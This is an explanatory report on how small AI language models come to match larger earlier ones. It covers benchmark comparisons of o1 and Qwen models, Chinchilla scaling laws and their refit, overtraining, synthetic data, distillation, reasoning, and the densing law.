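# Small AI models that match larger earlier ones, and whether AI-accelerated research would shorten the delay

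## Model size, training compute and capability

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, have become cheaper for a given level of ability. A much smaller model can often do what only the largest model could do a year or so earlier, because developers have found better training methods and data.

A table from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, contains a clear case of a small model catching up with an earlier leading one. OpenAI's o1, released on December 5, 2024, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score over several tests that the company Artificial Analysis publishes. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, released just under eight months later on July 29, 2025, scored 53. Users could reach o1 only over the internet, and Artificial Analysis' *o1* page lists its price as $15 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $60 per million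 that it produced. The Qwen model is free to download and fits on one gaming graphics card that costs under $2,500. Epoch AI's *o1* page ranks o1 first of 86 models at its release, so the small model had matched what was recently the world's best model, at least on this index.

OpenAI has never disclosed how large o1 is, so the pair's sizes can't be compared, but those of some later models can. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed to a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that scored within one point of two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, 28 and 63 times its size, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (*Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

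### Parameters, tokens and arithmetic

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word each. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

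Both o1 and the Qwen model are reasoning models, which learn during post-training to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This helps most on mathematics, programming and science, but it makes each answer longer and so more expensive. Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it, while OpenAI keeps the weights of o1 private.

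Two rules of thumb connect size to cost. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

- training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model, is about 6 × N × D;
- inference compute, the operations a trained model needs to produce an answer, is about 2 × N for each token.

The factor of 2 arises because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training also requires calculating how every parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more per parameter, for a total of 6. Both rules leave out the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which becomes considerable in long texts.

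In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into parallel blocks ("experts"), and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 30B A3B 2507 (Reasoning)* lists 30.5 billion total parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token. The model is fast because the compute per token depends on the active parameters. It needs about 6.6 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 61 billion.

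All 30.5 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. Epoch AI's method for deciding what fits on a graphics card assumes that users compress the weights to about 4 bits, or 0.54 bytes per parameter. At that rate the Qwen weights take up about 15 GiB. Epoch AI also allows 6.6 GiB for the working memory of a conversation and 2 GiB for overhead, bringing the total to about 24 GiB. The model would fit on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, which has just under 30 GiB, but would narrowly exceed the capacity of its predecessor, the RTX 4090, which has a little over 22 GiB. Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models outperform dense models with the same number of active parameters and underperform dense models with the same total.

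### Scaling laws

How much does size buy? Researchers usually answer with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates a model's size and training data to its loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The standard version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

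L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because natural text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. For example, doubling N multiplies the size penalty by 2^−α. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the observed losses.

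A fixed amount of training compute can be spent on a bigger model or on more text. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets in one experiment and trained models of many sizes within each. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models couldn't make good use of the data, and larger ones used up the budget after too few tokens. As budgets grew, the best model size (N) and number of training tokens (D) rose in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should therefore rise about 3.2 times, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data.

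Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens and comparing it with the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, each took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 operations to train. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. It also needs a quarter of the arithmetic for each token it produces. So a model a quarter the size of an earlier one can outperform it with about the same training compute, if the earlier model's developers allocated theirs poorly.

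Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may use a much higher ratio, a practice known as overtraining, to get a small model that is cheap to run.

The formula also puts a limit on that strategy. Take a small model with n parameters and give it unlimited data of the same kind. The data penalty vanishes and the loss approaches E + A/n^α, and no further text will bring it lower. The small model can therefore beat a large one, with N parameters and D tokens, only if

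A/n^α < A/N^α + B/D^β

Since n is smaller than N, the small model can match the large one only if the last term, which reflects the large model's shortage of data, is big enough. Gopher was trained on very little data for its size. To match a large model trained on plenty of data, a much smaller one needs different constants, which come from better data, a better architecture, a better training method, or distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model).

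The formula is more reliable as an explanation than as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well it predicts the loss of large training runs from smaller ones, and found that its errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The formula also describes only pretraining. Much of what separates a reasoning model from its predecessors happens after pretraining, and test scores are the usual evidence for those changes.

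### What "the same capability" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a certain range of difficulty. When every model fails or every model passes, the scores carry almost no information. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that a typical benchmark reaches the top of its range in one to three years.

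A composite index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average and replaces tests as models master them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and infers how hard each one is by comparing models that have taken several of them. Models score higher by doing well on the harder benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

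Whether two models have the same capability depends a good deal on which of these measures is used, as the comparison of o1 and the Qwen model shows. The figures below for o1 come from Design for Online's *OpenAI* page, and those for the Qwen model come from LLMBase's *alibaba Models* page. Both are aggregator pages that republish Artificial Analysis' measurements. Artificial Analysis' own page for the Qwen model has the same numbers for every row except AIME and MMLU-Pro.

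| Test | What it covers | o1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | competition mathematics | 72.3% | 90.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | short programming problems | 67.9% | 70.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 74.7% | 70.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | broad academic knowledge | 84.1% | 80.5% |
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | solving a customer's phone problem with tools | 62.6% | 28.1% |
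| Terminal-Bench Hard | multi-step work at a computer terminal | 12.9% | 5.3% |

The small model is ahead in competition mathematics and close behind on exam questions. On work that takes many steps and tools, it gets less than half of o1's score. The index version that produced the scores of 52 and 53 did not yet include the last two tests. Artificial Analysis added them in September 2025 and removed MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench in January 2026, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The two aggregators list later index scores of 30.7 for o1 and 22.4 for the Qwen model, probably from the January version. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the pattern in the table, because the two models no longer tie when the index includes more practical tasks.

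Neither model had changed in the meantime. The German edition of Artificial Analysis' *o1* page now lists o1 at an estimated 15, down from 52, purely because the tests have become harder. Scores from different versions of an index are therefore not comparable, and Willison's 52 for a 2026 model does not show that it matches o1.

The ECI also gives a longer catch-up time, fourteen months instead of eight. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, o1 has 142.67, and the first model clearly within the gaming-card size range to reach that level is a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026. The table covers few small models, so an untested one may have reached it sooner. But Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to popular benchmarks, which would make the catch-up look faster on tests than it is in ordinary use.

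### Which resource, and which delay

A newer model can match an older one's score with fewer parameters, less training compute or a lower price per task. The number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and so which machines can hold it. Training compute determines who can afford to build the model, and the price per task determines who can afford to use it.

Model size and training compute need not fall together. A dense model with 30 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly ten times as many as Gopher, although Gopher is nine times as large. Price need not fall with size either, because reasoning models write such long answers. Epoch AI mentions averages of 20,000 tokens per answer. A model with 3.3 billion active parameters uses about 1.3 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of that length. A dense model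 of Gopher's size would use as many on a reply of some 240 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs.

The capability lag, the time between the first model to reach a score and the first model of some cheaper kind to reach it, therefore needs a statement of which cheaper kind:

- The lag to open weights ends when any open-weight model reaches the score, whatever its size. That model may still be far out of reach for a private user. One with 1.7 trillion parameters, even compressed to 4 bits, would fill the memory of about 29 RTX 5090s.
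- The lag to consumer hardware ends when an open-weight model that fits on a single gaming card reaches the score. Epoch AI's estimates for this one average between 6 and 12 months.
- The lag to a fixed training budget ends when a developer with a set amount of training compute, say 10^24 operations, can train a model that reaches the score.

A rich company can end the lag to open weights or to consumer hardware by giving a model away, because those lags concern who can run a capability. A small model that was expensive to train does not shorten the lag to a fixed training budget, which concerns who can create the capability.

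The first question is how capabilities pass from large models to small ones, how quickly they do so by each of these measures, and which abilities are hardest to transfer. The second, whether faster research would shorten the lag, has become pressing as AI systems take over more of the research that produces better training methods. Faster research should help every developer reach existing scores with less compute. It should also help the leading developers, who have the most compute to apply to any new method, reach new scores sooner. The lag could shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on which effect is stronger.

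## How a small model is made to match a larger one

Developers have four main ways to improve a small model. They can train it on far more text than its size calls for, find or write better training text, train it on the outputs of a stronger model, or train it to reason at length before it answers. The best small models combine all four, so researchers can rarely credit a given result to one method. But they have also tested the methods separately, and the methods fail at different points.

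### Training for longer

Hoffmann and colleagues published values for the constants in their scaling law: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, one can calculate how much text a model with 8 billion parameters would need to match the loss of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

1. Chinchilla's size penalty is 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34, or 0.0835. Its data penalty is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.1632. Its loss is therefore about 0.247 above E.
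2. The small model's size penalty is 406.4 / (8 × 10^9)^0.34, or 0.1745. That leaves about 0.072 for its data penalty.
3. The data penalty falls to 0.072 when D = (410.7 / 0.072)^(1/0.28), which is about 26 trillion tokens.
4. By the 6 × N × D rule, training then takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, 2.1 times as many as Chinchilla took.

The small model takes more computation to train than Chinchilla but less to run. It needs 16 billion operations per token, compared with Chinchilla's 140 billion, so the savings offset the extra training once the model has processed about 5.3 trillion tokens for its users. But the formula implies that a model with 2.9 billion parameters or fewer could not match Chinchilla with any amount of training data. At 2.9 billion parameters, the penalty for size alone is 0.247, which equals Chinchilla's penalties for size and limited data combined.

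Unfortunately, the published constants are wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters a good deal when D is in the billions, and that their fitting program had stopped too early. The original team confirmed the second error. The published constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that Chinchilla itself used. The refitted ones give about 20. The same calculation comes out very differently with each set:

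| Constants | Tokens an 8-billion model needs | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Size below which no data suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 26 trillion | 2.1 times | 2.9 billion |
| Before rounding | 56 trillion | 4.6 times | 3.9 billion |
| Refitted | no amount is enough | – | 10.7 billion |

According to the refit, which deserves the most trust, an 8-billion-parameter model can't match Chinchilla on the same kind of text. Its loss would still be 0.017 higher after unlimited training, though the constants are uncertain enough that this could be wrong too. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows how much the constants can vary with the choice of training runs. Its estimate of A for Wikipedia text was 4.26 million with one selection of runs and 239 with another.

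The formula may also be wrong to add the two penalties together. *Skaling* (2026) tested a version in which they interact, and on one large set of training runs this cut the error in predicting bigger models by about two-thirds. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted a similar version and found that the larger penalty dominates. Adding the two left an error about three times as big. This dominance would limit the gains from overtraining, because once a small model has plenty of data, its size would account for nearly all of its remaining loss.

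Developers still overtrain heavily. Huang and colleagues checked 257 models with published parameter and token counts. Among dense models, the median was 210 training tokens per parameter for those with 10 to 100 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and about 6,800 for those with less than 1 billion. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), or about 1,900 per parameter. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team trained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, that is 60,000 tokens per parameter, or 3,000 times Chinchilla's ratio.

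Good text is too scarce for every developer to do this with new text alone, so developers train a model on the same text several times. Each pass ("epoch") helps a little less than the one before. For one of Huang and colleagues' models, with 134 million parameters, four passes over the same text were as useful as 3.0 to 3.9 passes over new text, so little is lost by repeating text a few times.

### Better text

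These constants all depend on the training text, so changing the text changes them. Microsoft's Phi models provided early evidence that changing the text could help. The series began in 2023 with a 1.3-billion-parameter programming model, trained on code that Microsoft had filtered for educational value and on textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. By December 2024 the series had reached Phi-4, which has about 14 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's table, Phi-4 scores 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, compared with 31% for the GPT-4 of June 2023. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, over 100 times as many as Phi-4.

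The same table also gives scores from LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Phi-4 scored slightly lower there than the old GPT-4, 1,258 against 1,275, even though it did almost twice as well on hard science questions. Training on text that resembles an exam mainly prepares a model for exams, and it is hard to say how much it helps with other tasks.

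The methods have since become routine and much larger in scale. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three of them:

- **Extraction.** A model that can read images transcribed large numbers of PDF-like documents, and a language model then cleaned up the result. This yielded trillions of tokens that ordinary web collection would have missed.
- **Synthesis.** Earlier Qwen models, including specialists in mathematics and programming, wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code.
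- **Selection.** The team labelled over 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety. It then used small trial models to work out the best mixture, choosing individual documents where earlier work had chosen whole sources.

The order of the training text also matters. Qwen3 models trained first on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then on 5 trillion higher-quality tokens with more science, code and synthetic material, and finally on long documents.

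The Qwen Team reports that each Qwen3 base model, meaning the model before post-training, performs about as well as a base model around twice its size from the previous generation, Qwen2.5. For instance, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model roughly equals the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which came out seven months earlier. The two families' dense models have nearly the same architecture, so the data and training recipe probably explain most of the difference.

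But the gains were uneven. The new 32-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% on MMLU-Pro, which demands more reasoning than the original MMLU, while the older model of the same size scored 55.1%. On a set of programming tests, the score rose from 66.3% to 72.1%. On MMLU itself, it rose only from 83.3% to 83.6%, although the older 72-billion-parameter model had reached 86.1%, so there was room to improve. Training on twice as much text, better chosen, improved the model's programming and reasoning but added little to its general knowledge.

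Developers can also select pretraining text to suit particular tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this by choosing text similar to the tasks on which the model will later be tested. This is sensible if those tasks represent what users want, but otherwise it raises the model's scores without making it more useful.

Some of this "better text" already comes from stronger models, whether or not the developer intends it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model only on web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may have picked up some of those models' knowledge indirectly.

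### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a small "student" model on a signal from a strong "teacher" model, a deliberate version of what happened to V3 by accident. The signal takes one of two forms.

In the simpler method, the teacher answers a large number of questions, and the student trains on the answers as if they were ordinary documents. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the token that the teacher wrote at each position. This requires only the text, so a developer can do it with a rival's model over the internet. American and Chinese companies are now in dispute over this practice.

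The richer form uses the teacher's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 entries, so the student can learn from 151,669 numbers at each position instead of a single choice. If the teacher thought "so" was nearly as good as "therefore", the student finds that out immediately, where it would otherwise need many examples. The usual objective is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

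KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. "Forward" KL, with the teacher as p and the student as q, heavily penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Swapping the roles gives "reverse" KL, which penalizes the student for producing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The reverse form suits a small student, which can't imitate everything and does better to master some of the teacher's good answers.

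With both forms, a student trained only on the teacher's answers doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes, even though in use it has to continue from whatever it has already written. On-policy distillation fixes this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade every token. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) gives a typical recipe, with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The student first learns from 20,000 solutions written by the teacher, using forward KL combined with ordinary text training. It then writes four answers to each of 50,000 new prompts and learns from the teacher's probabilities on those answers, using reverse KL.

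The main alternative is to train the small model directly with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer is correct. The Qwen Team compared the two methods on its 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs started from the same version of the model, which had already learned from its teachers' text, and used only mathematics and programming problems.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
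|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning on every test, in a tenth of the computing time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the saving to the amount of information the model gets from each attempt. Reinforcement learning provides about one bit, whether an answer of several thousand tokens was right, while a teacher model gives feedback on every token.

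The Qwen Team also makes the stronger claim that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve. It cites the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. For 2024, that share stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% after distillation. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference is one problem, as it is for 2025.

Guo and colleagues had run a similar comparison on a larger student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one copy on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by DeepSeek's larger models, using only the text. They gave another copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distilled copy solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, and the other solved 47.0%. On LiveCodeBench, they scored 57.2% and 40.2%, respectively.

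A 32-billion-parameter model may still be able to learn to reason by itself. Epoch AI's table lists the distilled copy at 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in January 2025, and QwQ-32B at 48 less than two months later. QwQ-32B is the same size, but Alibaba trained it mainly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's experiment shows that distillation was far easier, and perhaps that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on the small model was not especially good.

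Distillation, unlike the other methods, requires a stronger model that already exists. The training objective reaches its minimum when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so it doesn't reward the student for surpassing the teacher. In DeepSeek's case, the large model developed its reasoning habits by trial and error, at great expense, and the small ones were trained to copy them. Distillation can therefore make the delay between a large model and a small one very short, or even zero, but it can't produce the small one first. Alibaba released Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model on the same day as the 32-billion-parameter model that was one of the family's two teachers, and on the index the student scored 45 and the teacher 44.

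Researchers are trying to loosen the requirement that the teacher be stronger than the student. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) pushes students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters further in the direction in which a 30-billion-parameter teacher differs from a reference model, in the hope of surpassing the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the difference between two 4-billion-parameter models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it, and applies it to an 8-billion-parameter model. The second method is an exception to the requirement, but it helps a larger model learn from smaller ones, so it doesn't give a small model a way to overtake a large one.

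### Reasoning before answering

A model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so a small model can do little computation if it must answer at once. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can spread the problem over thousands of tokens, check its work and start again when it has gone wrong. The total computation then depends on how much the model writes as well as on its size.

Guo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. It solved 61.8% of them and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens.

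Users can switch Qwen3's reasoning on and off, so its results show how far longer reasoning can substitute for a larger model. The table compares the 1.7-billion-parameter model in both modes with the 235-billion-parameter model with reasoning off. All figures are from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

| Test | 1.7 billion, direct | 1.7 billion, reasoning | 235 billion, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 4.9% | 36.1% | 32.4% |
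| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 12.8% | 63.2% | 37.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.6% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| MMMLU (academic knowledge in 14 languages) | 48.3% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in 44 languages) | 42.6% | 51.8% | 75.6% |

When the small model reasons and the large one answers directly, the small model equals or beats one with 138 times as many parameters in mathematics and logic, and comes close in programming. It remains more than 20 points behind on the two tests of knowledge. This comparison favors the small model because the large one can also reason, and scores 80.8% on the same AIME problems when it does. Reasoning let small models catch up with the previous generation's large models, which answered directly, but gives them no such advantage over large models that also reason.

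The small model may also need more computation per answer. The 235-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts with 22 billion active parameters, 13 times as many as the small model, so the small model loses its advantage once its answers are more than 13 times as long. If it wrote as much as DeepSeek-R1 did on the competition problems, and the large model as little as GPT-4o, its answers would be 12 times as long and the two would need about the same computation. On the hardest problems, with answers of 18,000 tokens, the small model would need about twice as much as the large one. It would still need far less memory, under 1 GB compared with about 118 GB when both are compressed to 4 bits, which matters more to someone who has a single graphics card and can wait for an answer.

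A model can also use more computation at answer time by trying a problem several times. If it solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added this to the Chinchilla formula. They fixed both the training compute and the compute per answer, so that a smaller model gets more attempts, and fitted the result to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. The best choice was a much smaller model, trained on much more data, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They then trained such models, and these beat the Chinchilla-style ones.

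Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct one, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for an essay. The benefit also depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems, so its average success rate can mislead. With the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one attempt, a 1-billion-parameter model can make 70. If it has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it will solve 97% of them at least once. If it has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 5%, but it can never solve more than half. Roberts and colleagues allow for this spread in one of their two models and still find that overtraining is the better choice. Extra attempts are also a poor replacement for learned reasoning. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each AIME 2024 problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised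 its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

### Where the methods run out

Overtraining a small model keeps lowering its loss, but by less and less. Huang and colleagues' fitted law predicts that the loss of a model with 271 million parameters falls by 0.034 when its supply of unique text grows from 350 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, but by only 0.014 when it grows from 4,000 to 16,000. Even at 16,000, its predicted loss is 2.134, which is worse than the 2.114 that the team measured for a 778-million-parameter model trained on 12.5 tokens per parameter, repeated three times. The smaller model would also have used around 40 times as much training compute. This prediction goes well beyond the 400 tokens per parameter that the team tested.

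Some architectures try to avoid the limit by running the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. In *Hyperloop Transformers*, a model of this type with 136 million parameters predicted text better than a standard model with 238 million after both were trained on 12.5 billion tokens. After 100 billion tokens, the standard model was very slightly ahead. An advantage measured in a short training run may therefore disappear when developers overtrain the model as heavily as is now normal.

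Long pretraining can also make a model harder to improve afterwards. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) calls this "catastrophic overtraining" and finds it in models of several sizes and architectures. The damage is worst when the later training differs a lot from the pretraining, and the paper warns that efforts to make models smaller and cheaper to run will probably aggravate it. Roberts and colleagues also found that overtrained models were harder to fine-tune, but their small overtrained models still came out ahead after fine-tuning. They tested only models below 1 billion parameters on fairly simple tasks, so it is unclear whether the same holds for the models people use. Qwen3's results suggest that the problem is manageable, since its small models are extremely overtrained and still gained a great deal from distillation.

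Distillation works less well when the student is very small. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) tracked a 1.7-billion-parameter student as it learned mathematics from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 27.9% in the first 75 training steps, but only to 30.1% in the next 175. The Qwen3 family shows the effect of size more fully, because all of its models were trained on about the same amount of text and those with 14 billion parameters or fewer learned from the same two teachers. The scores below are averages over the Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of each test, with reasoning switched on.

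| Model | AIME 2024 | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 235 billion (teacher) | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| 32 billion (teacher) | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| 14 billion | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| 8 billion | 65.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 billion | 68.9% | 75.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 10.0% | 48.2% |

The students' scores fall slowly as model size decreases to 4 billion parameters, and quickly below that. The 4-billion model beats the 8-billion one in mathematics, but this is probably luck, because the test has so few problems. The 0.6-billion model has almost no mathematical ability, even though it had the same teachers and 60,000 training tokens per parameter.

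Reasoning can't supply facts that the model never stored. DeepSeek built R1 and its ordinary chat model V3 on the same base, so the difference between them comes from post-training. R1 scores 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math competition, about twice V3's 39.2%. But on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, R1 scores 30.1% and V3 24.9%. Reasoning can also hurt performance when the task is only to find something in a long document. On one such test, the Qwen Team found that its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 89.1% with reasoning off and 84.4% with it on.

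## How many parameters a given capability needs

The number of parameters a model needs depends on the task. A small reasoning model can perform about as well as a much larger model in mathematics while storing far fewer facts. The best-known estimate of how fast the required number falls gives a single rate for all tasks, with the number halving about every three and a half months.

### The densing law

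The estimate comes from *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The paper defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's own number of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

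The team never trained a reference model that large. They estimated what one would score from much smaller models:

1. They trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then measured each model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions and fitted L = aN^−α + bD^−β, which is the Chinchilla formula without the constant E.
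2. Models this small mostly guess at random, so their benchmark scores are useless. To connect loss to scores, the team took larger open models, measured both, and fitted an S-shaped curve, S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d.
3. For each model they wanted to rate, they ran the two formulas backwards. The score S gives a loss L̂, and the loss gives an effective parameter count, N̂ = ((L̂ − bD₀^−β) / a)^(−1/α). D₀ is the amount of text on which the imaginary reference model trains, which they set at 1 trillion tokens.
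4. They divided by the real parameter count to get the density, ρ = N̂ / N.

Xiao and colleagues did this for 29 open base models, starting with Meta's Llama-1 of February 2023. They used five benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, BBH for logic, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, and the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. A straight line through the highest densities to date gave

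ln(ρmax) = At + B

where t is the number of days since Llama-1's release and B sets the starting level. A came out at about 0.0073 per day. Density doubles whenever At grows by ln 2, or 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0073, which is 95 days or 3.1 months. With A rounded to 0.007 it is 99 days, close to the 3.3 months in the preprint's summary. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months.

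These rates compound quickly. Suppose that a model with 70 billion parameters is the densest of its day. The law predicts that models of the following sizes will match it:

| Doubling time | Growth in density per year | Size after one year | Size after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 months | 12.4 times | 5.6 billion | 450 million |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | 6.5 billion | 600 million |

Some real pairs of models fit the law. MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B after four months, slightly faster than predicted.

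### Problems with the law

*Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), a LessWrong post mainly about another paper, calls the densing law "very suspect", partly because it depends on a family of tiny in-house models. The largest reference model was trained on about 50 billion tokens, but the formula is applied at 1 trillion tokens and to effective sizes at least 15 times larger than any model the team trained. An error in the constant a would shift every density by the same factor without affecting the growth rate, but an error in the exponent α would change the rate. If the true α were a third larger than the fitted one, an apparent tenfold gain would be 5.6-fold, and the doubling time would be 4.7 months instead of 3.5.

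One of the team's own results may reflect such an error. They trained the reference models on the same collection of text as their group's MiniCPM-3-4B, yet that model has a density of about 3. Longer training or a better recipe may explain this, but so could a faulty extrapolation. A factor of 3 equals about five and a half months of progress at the law's pace.

The law also doesn't account for training compute. Because D₀ is constant, a model looks denser if its developer trains it on more text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better data. So the law describes models that need less memory but may not take less compute to train.

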